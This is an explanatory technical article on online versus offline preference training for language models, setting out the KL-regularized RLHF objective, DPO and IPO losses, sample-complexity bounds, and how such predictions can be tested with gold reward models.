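# Online versus offline preference training: do experiments match the predictions of KL-regularized RLHF theory?

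## What are offline and online preference training, and what does the KL penalty do?

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. It comes after developers have trained the model to predict text and fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 2. Offline training uses a dataset of judgements that was completed before training began. In online training, developers keep collecting judgements during training, on answers that the model writes as it changes. Online training takes more work, because the model has to keep writing answers and a person or another model has to keep judging them. Since 2023 theorists have proved bounds on how much online training should help, and other groups have measured its benefit in experiments,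 mostly in 2024 and 2025.

A prompt, x, is the text a user sends, and a response, a, is the model's full reply. A policy, π, is the language model viewed as a probability distribution, where π(a|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response a. The reference policy, π0, is the model before preference training. Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. The label may come from people, an AI judge, or a reward model, which is a network that gives each response a numerical score.

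To get from comparisons to numbers, most of this work relies on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a true reward r(x,a), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(a1 beats a2 | x) = σ(r(x,a1) − r(x,a2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 0.5 raises the better response's chance to 62%, and a difference of 1 raises it to 73%. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the main theoretical paper on the subject, assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, a single label is weak evidence of which response is better, because even the best possible response loses to the worst about a quarter of the time.

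They also assume that the reward is linear in features. Each response is described by a list of d numbers, φ(x,a), such as its length or politeness, and the reward is the weighted sum ⟨θ, φ(x,a)⟩ with unknown weights θ. The learner then has to find d weights instead of a separate reward for every possible text, and each comparison gives information only about the features on which the two responses differ. The assumption simplifies human taste to keep the proofs short, and Xiong and colleagues state that the analysis extends to richer reward classes with a similar low-dimensional structure.

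### The objective and its solution

Training a model simply to maximize reward tends to ruin it. A policy that maximizes a "safety" reward, for instance, refuses to answer anything. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)) over responses that π itself writes. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when π favours responses that π0 seldom produces. For a single prompt the objective is

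J(π) = E[r(x,a)] − β·KL(π‖π0)

with the average taken over responses from π. The KL coefficient, β, sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference policy. Over many prompts, one averages J. The policy that maximizes this objective under the true reward is the target policy, π*, and it has a closed form:

π*(a|x) = π0(a|x)·exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a few lines, and Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write it out in an appendix. Substituting the formula for π* into the objective turns J(π) into β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes exactly when π equals π*. The same line of algebra yields the yardstick for everything that follows. Suboptimality,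 the amount by which a trained policy falls below the target policy on the KL-regularized objective, is J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π*).

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Probability under π0 | Reward | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 56.1% | 0.06% |
| B | 25% | 0.5 | 33.0% | 3.3% |
| C | 5% | 1 | 10.9% | 96.7% |

At β = 1 the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 1.65 and 2.72, and the target policy stays close to the original. Average reward rises from 0.175 to 0.274 at a KL divergence of 0.05. At β = 0.1 the multipliers are 1, 148 and about 22,000, average reward reaches 0.98, and the KL divergence is 2.8. The coefficient also affects how well a given policy scores. A model that always writes C, the best response, scores 1 − β·log 20. At β = 1 that is −2.0, far worse than the original policy's 0.175. At β = 0.1 the same model scores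 within 0.004 of the optimum.

The penalty also helps prevent over-optimization, in which the training score keeps rising while true quality falls. This can happen because nobody can observe r, so developers train on a proxy, a reward model fit to a limited set of comparisons. The proxy is most accurate on responses like those in its training data, and over-optimization occurs when a policy moves far enough from them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, plotted quality against KL divergence from the reference policy for T5 models of 770 million parameters, which are small and old by present standards. On four datasets, quality rose and then fell. Researchers use such plots, called reward-KL curves, to compare two training methods at an equal distance from the starting model, so that neither gets credit merely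 for having moved further.

How fast the proxy goes wrong depends on coverage, meaning how well the training responses represent those that the target policy would produce. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) measures this with a coverage coefficient, D². For two candidate reward functions, it divides their squared disagreement on one response by their average squared disagreement over responses from π0. D² is the largest value this ratio can reach for any pair of candidates and any response, so a larger coefficient means worse coverage. In the three-response example, if any assignment of rewards is possible, D² is 1/0.05 = 20, because two candidates can differ only on C, which π0 writes 5% of the time. A reference policy that wrote A, B and C equally often would have D² = 3. At β = 0.1, the target policy writes C, the badly covered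 response, 97% of the time. Real models can move much further from the reference policy. Xiong and colleagues cite training runs at Anthropic in which the KL divergence from the initial model passed 25. In natural-log units, that makes a typical response from the trained model tens of billions of times likelier than it was under the reference policy.

### Two routes to the target policy

In the older method, developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry formula. They then run a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), to maximize the score r(x,a) − β·log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)). PPO has the model write responses, scores them, and shifts probability towards the high-scoring ones in small steps. It works, but training is unstable. It also uses a lot of memory, because the reward model, the reference model and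 a value network must be loaded alongside the model being trained.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Take the logarithm of the closed form and solve for the reward:

r(x,a) = β·log(π*(a|x)/π0(a|x)) + β·log Z(x)

The awkward term Z(x) sums over every possible response, so no one can compute it for a language model. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. One can therefore write the probability of a preference in terms of the policy alone and fit the policy directly by maximum likelihood. With a_w for the winning response and a_l for the losing one, the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) is

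L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β·log(π(a_w|x)/π0(a_w|x)) − β·log(π(a_l|x)/π0(a_l|x)) ) ]

In the table above, the log-ratios of C and A differ by 1 at β = 1 and by 10 at β = 0.1. Multiplying either difference by β gives 1, the true reward difference. So the same comparisons lead to different policies depending on β, as they should. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did at least as well as PPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

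The β in the DPO loss does less than it appears to when the data look certain. If one response wins every comparison, the Bradley-Terry formula requires an infinite reward difference, and DPO drives the loser's probability to zero whatever the value of β. A true preference of 80% is enough to cause this in small samples: label the same pair three times and the better response wins all three about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the effect in toy problems with three or four possible responses. They suggest that the reward-model route suffers less from it because a reward network, in practice, never fits infinite values. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the reward with the probability of winning against the policy that produced the data. This quantity cannot exceed 1. The loss is

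L_IPO(π) = E[ ( log(π(a_w|x)/π0(a_w|x)) − log(π(a_l|x)/π0(a_l|x)) − 1/(2β) )² ]

IPO pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a finite number, 0.5 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 0.1. Suppose there are two responses, equally likely at the start, and one always wins. DPO ends up giving the winner a probability of 100% at any β, while IPO gives it 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. The drawback is that IPO's target policy differs somewhat from the π* of the closed form, because IPO maximizes win probability instead of reward.

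### Where the responses come from

Neither loss specifies the policy μ that generated the responses. In offline training, μ is fixed. The response pairs come from a dataset, ideally one that π0 generated, and the model being trained generates no responses. When the data come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the starting model on the winning responses before running DPO, which narrows the mismatch between the starting model and μ.

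Fully online training sets the sampling policy μ equal to the current policy at every gradient step. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024), the formulas for the offline and online IPO losses differ only in the sampling policy. Training treats the sampled responses as data and does not differentiate through the sampling step. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, DPO's target policy remains a stationary point of the online loss. IPO's target changes, because the offline version aims for a policy that beats the fixed data, whereas the online version aims for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a policy that is a best response to itself.

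Iterative DPO lies between the two. The model writes a batch of response pairs, a label source compares them, and DPO runs on the accumulated data. The cycle then repeats, perhaps three times or perhaps weekly for months. Xiong and colleagues measure the KL penalty from the original π0 in every round, while other iterative schemes use the previous round's model as the new reference. Updating the reference keeps each step short but doesn't limit the total distance from π0, and over many rounds the reward term comes to dominate. Such a scheme no longer optimizes the objective J above, which matters for any comparison with theory.

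### Two meanings of "online"

In online training, the model writes new responses during training, and someone has to label them. Papers use "online" for two quite different experiments, which differ in who does the labelling.

In online training with fresh labels, the true label source judges the new comparisons. Llama 2 is the standard industrial example. According to Xiong and colleagues, Meta began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected about 1.4 million more from people during training. Theorists often call this mixture of existing and new data "hybrid" and reserve "online" for learning from scratch. In controlled experiments, the labels can come from a gold reward model, a large reward model used as a substitute for true human preferences.

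In online training with proxy labels, developers fit a proxy reward model to the fixed dataset once, and that model then labels everything the policy writes, with no further human judgement. Tang and colleagues use "online" in this way, and so does *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a widely used open recipe whose proxy is trained on a mix of public preference datasets. The usage continues in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), which describes fitting a preference model to the offline pairs as the first stage of iterative DPO.

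Xiong and colleagues instead call training online only if it queries humans again. By that definition, PPO against a fixed reward model is offline, though most practitioners would call it the standard example of online RLHF. Zhao and colleagues mix the two definitions. They name PPO as the most representative online algorithm, but a few sentences later they say that online algorithms require further interaction with the preference oracle, their term for the true label source. PPO with a fixed reward model has no such interaction.

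In the theory, online training has an advantage because it collects new comparisons from the true label source, and these supply information about regions that the old data missed. The bounds are stated in terms of the number of such queries. Proxy labels cannot add this information, since whatever the proxy has learned about human preferences was already in the fixed dataset. Tang and colleagues make the same point. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the online learner has access to the true reward, so it is expected to do better, but there is no obvious reason to expect a gap when a proxy is fitted to the same pairs. If a gap appears, it must come from how training uses the information. Xiong and colleagues hypothesize that a reward model generalizes better than a policy does from the same number of comparisons.

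### A note on notation

The papers use different symbols, and in one case the difference reverses the stated direction of a result. All formulas above use β for the KL coefficient.

| Source | The KL coefficient β appears as |
|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | β |
| Tang and colleagues | β |
| Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues | τ |
| Calandriello and colleagues | τ |
| Xiong and colleagues | η |
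| Zhao and colleagues | 1/η |

The original papers also use β for other quantities. In Xiong and colleagues it multiplies a penalty for statistical uncertainty, and in Calandriello and colleagues it sets how far sampling leans towards the reference policy. Tang and colleagues give the IPO target as β/2 in their main text, but the general formula in their appendix implies 1/(2β), which agrees with the original derivation. The inconsistency in η matters most. Xiong and colleagues write the target policy as π0·exp(r/η) and Zhao and colleagues write it as π0·exp(ηr), so a sample requirement that grows in proportion to η in the latter paper shrinks as the KL penalty gets heavier.

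## What do the theoretical bounds predict about online and offline training?

The theoretical bounds concern how many labelled comparisons a learner needs to bring its policy within a tolerable suboptimality ε, say 0.01, of the target policy. An upper bound proves that a particular algorithm succeeds with a stated number of comparisons. A lower bound proves that every algorithm using fewer than a stated number fails on the hardest problems of some class. Proving that online training needs fewer comparisons than offline training requires an offline lower bound that exceeds an online upper bound, and only a few recent results meet that standard. Theorists often compare an online upper bound with a larger offline upper bound instead, which proves little because the offline bound may be loose.

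Almost all of these papers make the same three assumptions: the true reward is among the candidates the learner considers (realizability), the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and an exact optimizer turns any reward estimate r̂ into the best policy for that estimate, π0·exp(r̂/β)/Z. The third assumption removes most of what makes preference training hard in practice, including the instability of PPO. All remaining error comes from the reward estimate, so the required number of comparisons depends on the number of features or candidate rewards, not on the size of the language model. The bounds also hide constants and logarithms, so they show how requirements scale but are not suitable for budgeting an annotation project.

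### How far the target policy can move

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the target policy changes the probability of any response by a factor of at most exp(1/β), up or down. That limit is about 2.7 at β = 1, 22,000 at β = 0.1, and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. According to Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, standard implementations set β between 0.01 and 0.1, although real reward models' scores are not limited to between 0 and 1.

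Suppose π0 writes one excellent response, with reward 1, once in 22,000 attempts, and all its other responses have reward 0. At β = 1 the target policy writes the excellent response about once in 8,100 attempts, so a learner that misses it loses almost nothing. At β = 0.1 the target policy writes it half the time. An offline dataset of 10,000 pairs from π0 contains 20,000 responses, and there is a 40% chance that the excellent one is not among them. The offline learner then has no data on a response that makes up half of the target policy's output. An online learner can also miss the response at first, but once it has turned up and won a few comparisons, the model writes it more often and it is labeled again in later comparisons.

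A common measure of this difficulty is the coverage ratio C*, the largest value of π*(a|x)/π0(a|x) over all prompts and responses. It is at most exp(1/β) and at most one divided by the smallest probability that π0 gives to any response. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, where π0 writes C 5% of the time, C* is 2.2 at β = 1, 19 at β = 0.1 and 20 at β = 0.02. The coefficient D² does not depend on the target policy, so it is 20 for every β.

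### Bounds in which β does not change the rate

Xiong and colleagues prove one bound for each of three situations, always for a reward that is linear in d features and always in terms of suboptimality. Their offline learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty before it optimizes. Theorists call this pessimism. A response that looks good on thin evidence loses most of its apparent advantage. Their Theorem 1 holds for any policy π that one wants to compare against, the target policy included:

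J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2b·‖E[φ(x,π)] − ν‖, where ‖v‖ = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The trained policy is π̂, and φ(x,π) is the average feature vector of π's responses. Usually ν is the average feature vector of π0's responses, and b is a width that grows roughly as √d. The matrix Σ accumulates the feature differences between the two responses in every comparison. If k comparisons differ by one unit in some direction, the uncertainty in that direction is about 1/√k. Suboptimality therefore shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of informative comparisons, so halving ε takes four times as many labels.

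Many comparisons are uninformative. In the three-response example, only 9.5% of pairs sampled from π0 compare response C with a different response. Ten thousand labels therefore include about 950 that bear on C, which the target policy writes 97% of the time at β = 0.1. However poor the data, Theorem 1 implies that with high probability pessimistic training does not make the model worse than π0, because the right-hand side of the bound is zero when π = π0.

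Theorem 2 covers the hybrid case, in which the learner starts from an offline dataset and collects T further batches of m comparisons. In each new pair, one response comes from the current best policy and the other from π0. The bound has this shape, leaving out a subtracted KL term:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ √(d/m) + b·‖E[φ(x,π*) − φ(x,π0)]‖

The matrix that defines the norm now includes both offline and online comparisons. Online data help because they vary in the direction that the norm measures, from π0 towards the target policy. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, once the current policy is close to the target policy, 92% of the online pairs compare response C with another response, versus 9.5% of the offline pairs. A thousand online labels therefore include as many comparisons with C as nearly ten thousand offline labels.

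However, the theorem does not establish this benefit in general. To reach an explicit rate, Xiong and colleagues drop the online data's contribution to coverage and assume that the offline data already cover the target policy reasonably well. They call the result conservative and argue informally that intermediate policies should cover the target much better "for many average instances". The hybrid bound makes an online advantage plausible, but its size has to be measured in experiments.

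Theorem 3 drops the coverage assumption. The second response in each pair comes from an exploring policy, which the learner chooses to be as uncertain as possible relative to the current policy, provided its KL penalty doesn't exceed the information it is expected to bring. After about d·log T rounds of d/ε² comparisons each, roughly d²/ε² in all, at least one of the policies is within ε of the target. With 20 features and ε = 0.01, that means about 90 rounds of 200,000 comparisons, while practical recipes often stop at three rounds. The exploring policy is also hard to build because there is no formula for the uncertainty of a neural network's prediction, so practitioners use substitutes such as the disagreement among several reward models.

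The number of comparisons grows as 1/ε² in all three situations, whatever the value of the KL coefficient β. This coefficient determines the target policy, and so which responses the data must cover, but Xiong and colleagues do not use it to speed up learning.

### How the KL penalty reduces the cost of errors

Zhao and colleagues found that the older analysis overstated the damage an inaccurate reward estimate can do. The target policy sits at the top of the KL-regularized objective, where the slope is zero, so a small mistake in the policy costs very little. In their derivation the first-order effect of a reward error cancels, which leaves

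J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β)·Var[r̂(x,a) − r(x,a)]

The variance is taken over responses sampled from a policy between the trained policy and the target policy. The reward error enters only as its square, and a stronger KL penalty reduces its effect.

Suppose that in the three-response example, at β = 0.1, the estimate for response C is 0.9 when its true reward is 1. The older argument gives an upper bound of 0.2 on the resulting suboptimality, and the variance formula gives 0.008. The actual suboptimality is 0.003. Halving the error to 0.05 reduces it to about 0.0005. The average squared error of the reward estimate falls in inverse proportion to the number of labels, so suboptimality does too, and the number of labels needed to reach suboptimality ε grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

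Their algorithm collects data in two stages. In the first, the learner compares responses from π0 until it knows every reward to within about β. The squared error on any response is at most D² times the average squared error, so this takes about D²/β² comparisons. The learner then builds an intermediate policy from the estimate. With every reward known to within β, no response can be much rarer under the intermediate policy than under the policies in the variance formula (the proof allows a factor of e⁴, about 55). In the second stage the learner compares responses from the intermediate policy, which needs about 1/(βε) comparisons. The total is

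D²/β² + 1/(βε)

and coverage adds to the requirement instead of multiplying it. If the learner draws every pair from π0, the same variance formula gives D²/(βε). For D² = 20 and ε = 0.01, the numbers are:

| β | First stage, D²/β² | Second stage, 1/(βε) | Two-stage total | All pairs from π0, D²/(βε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.02 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |

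The two-stage learner needs fewer labels than the offline learner at both settings, about a seventh as many at β = 0.1 and more than half as many at β = 0.02. With D² held constant, its relative advantage shrinks as β falls, because the first stage has to estimate every reward to a precision of β. If β falls below ε, the first stage alone needs more labels than the whole offline dataset contains.

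The prediction changes if experimenters fix the number of labels and compare quality, as they usually would. With 10,000 comparisons and D² = 20, the bound on suboptimality is lower for the two-stage learner than for the offline learner by about 0.01 at β = 0.2, 0.02 at β = 0.1 and 0.03 at β = 0.05. Below β ≈ 0.045, the first stage uses all the labels and the two-stage guarantee no longer holds. The gap in quality should therefore widen as β falls, until the labels run out.

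Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for both online and offline learners. For small ε and β below 1/4, every algorithm needs, on some problem, at least the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε² comparisons, multiplied by the logarithm of the size of the reward class. Online training can therefore reduce only the comparisons needed for coverage. The additive form also depends on measuring coverage by D². When they measure it by how far nearby policies can raise the probability of a response, their bound is again a product, coverage times 1/(βε), and they leave open whether it can be improved.

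### Proven limits on offline training

Matching upper and lower bounds for offline training appeared in 2026. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, consider S prompts with A possible responses each, all treated separately, with no shared features. The learner sees noisy numerical rewards, not preferences, for responses that π0 generated. It needs about S·A·C*/(βε) observations when β is larger than ε, and about S·A·C*/ε² when β is smaller. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, writes both cases as K·C*/(ε·max{ε, β}), with K = S·A, and extends the analysis to multi-step tasks with partly random outcomes, where the requirement also grows with the cube of the effective number of steps.

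The coverage ratio multiplies the offline requirement, but Ji and colleagues report that the best online result for the same kind of problem, with a single prompt, has no coverage factor. Total suboptimality over T rounds grows as (A/β)·log²T, so an average suboptimality of ε takes roughly A/(βε) observations. For the earlier three-response example with ε = 0.01, the two upper bounds compare as follows.

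| β | Coverage ratio C* | Offline | Online | Offline ÷ online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 650 | 300 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 58,000 | 3,000 | 19 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 300,000 | 15,000 | 20 |

The ratio of the two requirements is C*. It rises steeply as β falls from 1 to 0.1, then levels off. It can't exceed 20 here, because π0 already produces the best response 5% of the time and no policy can produce it more than 100% of the time. For a language model, C* can rise past 20 towards exp(1/β), because most possible long responses have tiny probabilities under π0.

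Ji and colleagues work with observed rewards, while Kim and colleagues prove a separation for preference labels and for an algorithm used in practice. In their on-policy DPO, the current model writes both responses in every pair, the true label source compares them, and DPO runs on the newest batch with the original π0 as the reference. Policies have the form π0·exp(θ·φ)/Z, where the weights θ are the reward weights divided by β and have length at most R. For bounded rewards, R grows as 1/β. The coverage coefficient C compares the variation of the features under the target policy with their variation under the sampling policy, in the worst case over policies within distance R of the target. C can be as large as exp(2R).

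Their measure of error is also different. Here ε is the distance between the learned weights and the true ones, which is stricter than suboptimality. To reach it, offline DPO needs at least about C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, while on-policy DPO needs about

max{ R²/ε², C·ln(R/ε) }

Kim and colleagues' introduction gives the on-policy figure as C·ln(1/ε), omitting the R²/ε² in the full statement. If we instead measure error by KL divergence δ from the target policy, the offline lower bound becomes C/δ, which is consistent with the faster rate of Zhao and colleagues.

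With R = 10, which corresponds to β of about 0.1, and C = 22,000, the formulas give a requirement of 2.2 million comparisons offline and about 100,000 on-policy for ε = 0.1. For a crude ε = 1, they give 22,000 offline and about 51,000 on-policy, so the on-policy advantage disappears. Both methods need about C comparisons before they learn anything reliable, but as ε shrinks, only offline training needs further multiples of C.

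The proof depends on what Kim and colleagues call the coverage improvement principle. A large enough first batch moves the policy into a region around the target where coverage is better everywhere. Each label in the next batch is then more informative, so the region shrinks again, by a constant factor each round. About ln(R/ε) rounds are enough, or five in the example. Under a slightly stronger assumption about how coverage improves, the learner can make the batches smaller as it goes and finish with one large batch, using not many more labels in total than the first and last batches combined. In practice, that would mean collecting more labels early, while coverage is bad, and again at the end, when precision matters.

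The result assumes that the reward is linear in the features, that the features vary in every direction under the target policy, and that coverage worsens smoothly with distance from that policy. The offline lower bound describes a contrived worst case in which the target policy is nearly uniform and π0 puts almost all its probability on one response. Ordinary fine-tuned models are unlikely to be that concentrated on most prompts. Still, this is the clearest case of an offline lower bound above an online upper bound for preference data.

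Kim and colleagues also derive the policy that training reaches if each round uses the latest model as its reference. After K rounds of exact optimization, the result is π0·exp(K·r/β)/Z, which is the target policy for a KL coefficient of β/K. For example, five such rounds at β = 0.1 produce the target policy for β = 0.02.

### What fresh labels contribute

The counts above assume noise-free labels from the true source. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) study noisy labels, where each annotator flips some labels at random to protect privacy. If each label is correct with probability α, then n labels are about as informative as (2α − 1)²·n clean ones. For example, when one label in ten is flipped, 10,000 labels are about as informative as 6,400 clean ones. A fair comparison of online and offline training therefore has to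 match the quality of the labels as well as their number.

Proxy labels do not add to these counts. Kim and colleagues note that on-policy training converges to the preferences of the source of its labels, so with a proxy the learner approaches π0·exp(r̂/β)/Z, where r̂ is the proxy's score. The gap between this policy and the target policy depends only on the proxy's error. In the example where the estimate for response C was 0.9 instead of 1, the remaining suboptimality is 0.003, and more proxy labels would not reduce it.

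Under the theory's assumptions, iterating against a proxy does not even speed up learning what the proxy already contains. Kim and colleagues point out that in the linear setting, a learner with access to the proxy's numerical scores can recover the proxy's weights exactly from a finite sample, without iterating. If online training with proxy labels beats offline training in an experiment, the cause must be something outside these assumptions, such as imperfect optimization.

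### Does the learner have to explore deliberately?

Theorists disagree about whether an online learner must seek out responses it is unsure about. Theorem 3 of Xiong and colleagues depends on an exploring policy. Wu, Thareja and colleagues also use optimism, which raises the estimated reward of uncertain responses so that the model tries them. They prove that with this method, total suboptimality over T rounds grows only as log T.

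Wu, Yang and colleagues use neither device. Their greedy learner samples one response from the best policy under the current reward estimate and the other from π0, then refits the estimate with the new label added. It also achieves total suboptimality of order log T, and its offline version needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε. They explain this by the exp(1/β) limit. Every policy that could be the target gives each response at least some fraction of the probability that π0 gives it, so sampling from π0 never misses any response entirely.

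The number of comparisons in their offline condition grows exponentially in 1/β. The condition requires at least 6·exp(2/β + 1)/(βε) comparisons sampled from π0, times the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. Leaving out the logarithm, at ε = 0.01 that is about 12,000 comparisons for β = 1 and 8 trillion for β = 0.1. In their simulations, which used six possible responses and β = 1, greedy sampling nearly matched optimism, with slightly higher total suboptimality. The target policy in that setting makes no response more than 2.7 times as likely as π0 does, so there is very little for exploration to find.

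Liu proves that greedy estimation can fail on offline data when β is small. The example is a single decision with a very large number of responses, most of them seen rarely or never. Some of these get high scores by chance, and the factor exp(r̂/β) then gives them a large probability. This can happen when β falls below roughly the range of the rewards divided by log n, or about 0.1 for n = 10,000 observations and rewards between 0 and 1. Pessimism prevents this failure. The algorithm of Ji and colleagues penalizes a response seen N times in proportion to 1/√N, which cancels the benefit of a single lucky score. Liu's example uses observed rewards, so it does not directly contradict a theorem about preference labels, but the greedy guarantee is already vacuous at that β.

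Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in the worst case, any learner starting from π0, online or offline, needs about as many samples as its coverage coefficient. This seems to conflict with Theorem 3 of Xiong and colleagues, which has no coverage term. The most likely explanation is that the theorem relies on an exact optimizer, which can use a formula for the policy to raise the probability of a response that has never been sampled. A learner that can only draw samples from its current model can't do this until the response appears in a sample.

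Kim and colleagues propose a compromise that needs only two rounds. Half of the data comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which the learner computes before training so that it covers every feature direction evenly. This method needs about d·R²/ε² comparisons, with no coverage coefficient. However, the learner must solve a small optimization problem over all possible responses to each prompt, which no one can do exactly for a language model.

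### Testable predictions

Taken together, the bounds give five predictions and leave one question open.

1. Given the same number of true labels, online training ends closer to the target policy than offline training. The advantage should be small or absent when labels are so few that neither method has learned much, and it should grow as the budget passes the coverage coefficient.

2. At a fixed number of labels, the gap widens as β falls, because the target policy moves towards responses that the offline data seldom contain. The widening should stop when π0 already writes the best responses fairly often, or when the budget is too small for even the first round to succeed.

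3. Offline training matches online training when its data cover the target policy, and the order of the data does not matter. The likelihood and the matrix Σ are both sums over comparisons. If an experimenter saves every pair from an online run, shuffles them and trains a new model on the whole set, the result should be as good.

4. Fresh responses without fresh true labels add no information about the reward, and training hard against a proxy should eventually lower true quality.

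5. A few rounds capture most of the gain. Zhao and colleagues need two stages, and Kim and colleagues need a number that grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. The outlier is Theorem 3 of Xiong and colleagues, with its d·log T rounds.

It remains an open question whether deliberate exploration improves on sampling from the current model. That depends on how rarely a real language model writes the responses that its target policy would favour, which none of these proofs can establish. If such responses appear once in 20 samples, exploration should make no visible difference, but if they appear once in 22,000, ordinary sampling would use most of its labels before finding them.

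## How can these predictions be tested?

Nobody can test these predictions by training a language model and comparing its suboptimality with a formula. Suboptimality is measured from the target policy, and finding that policy would require the true reward of every possible response. The formulas also give no exact value. A lower bound describes the hardest problem in a class, and a particular model and set of prompts are probably far from the hardest case. An offline run that succeeds with a tenth of the labels in the lower bound of Ji and colleagues therefore does not contradict that bound.

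The factors that theorists leave out can be large. Zhao and colleagues' result for preference labels multiplies the amount of data in both stages of collection by e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. This factor is 2.7 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and 148 if they lie between 0 and 5.

Comparing the guarantees for greedy sampling and optimistic exploration doesn't settle which works better, because both are upper bounds on suboptimality and either method may do much better than its bound. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, bound the total suboptimality of greedy sampling by an expression that contains the factor e^(2/β). The matching bound for optimistic exploration instead contains the eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner can keep meeting responses that its earlier data did not settle. The greedy guarantee is better when the eluder dimension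 exceeds 7.4 at β = 1, or 485 million at β = 0.1. This suggests that optimism should matter more as β falls.

Experiments can test the direction of an effect, such as whether online training beats offline training with the same number of labels, or whether the gap grows as β falls. If a prediction fails, either one of the theorem's assumptions is false for language models or the prediction went beyond what the theorem proves. For example, if online DPO does worse than offline DPO with the same number of labels, the online labels may have been less informative, or the training may have been unstable. Instability would count against the assumption of an exact optimizer, but not against the statistical argument. One way to tell which is to fit a reward model to each set of labels and use it only to pick the best of several responses from the reference policy, which involves no policy training.

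### Stand-ins for the quantities in the theory

| Quantity in the theory | What experimenters use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | A gold reward model's score, or a win rate under a judge | The scorer has its own tastes |
| KL divergence from π0 | An average over sampled responses | Sampling noise |
| KL coefficient β | The coefficient in the training loss | Its meaning depends on the scale of the rewards |
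| Number of comparisons | The number of distinct labelled pairs | Labels can be cleaner or noisier than the theory assumes |
| Coverage | The source of the responses | It ranks datasets but gives no coefficient |

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed alternative. As the win rate nears 100%, further gains in reward raise it less. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raising the reward advantage from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the win rate, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3. Two strong methods can therefore have similar win rates even when their rewards differ substantially.

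Experimenters estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over them. The coefficient β is harder to compare between studies. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the target policy as dividing β by ten, so only the ratio of β to the spread of the rewards can be compared.

Nobody can compute the coverage coefficients D² and C* for a language model, since both require a maximum over all possible responses. Researchers instead train on responses from different sources, such as the reference policy, another model or a later checkpoint, and see which gives the best result.

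### The gold-reward-model design

Much of the controlled work uses a design from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to measure over-optimization, but the effects are small and human labels are expensive. They therefore replaced human labelers with a reward model and defined its scores as the truth. The experiment had five steps.

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on answers written by people. The main one had 1.2 billion parameters and served as the reference policy.
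2. They sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters picked each winner. This gave 100,000 labelled pairs, of which they held back a tenth for validation.
3. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
4. They optimized against a proxy, either with PPO or with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one.
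5. They scored the results with the gold model, which had played no part in the optimization.

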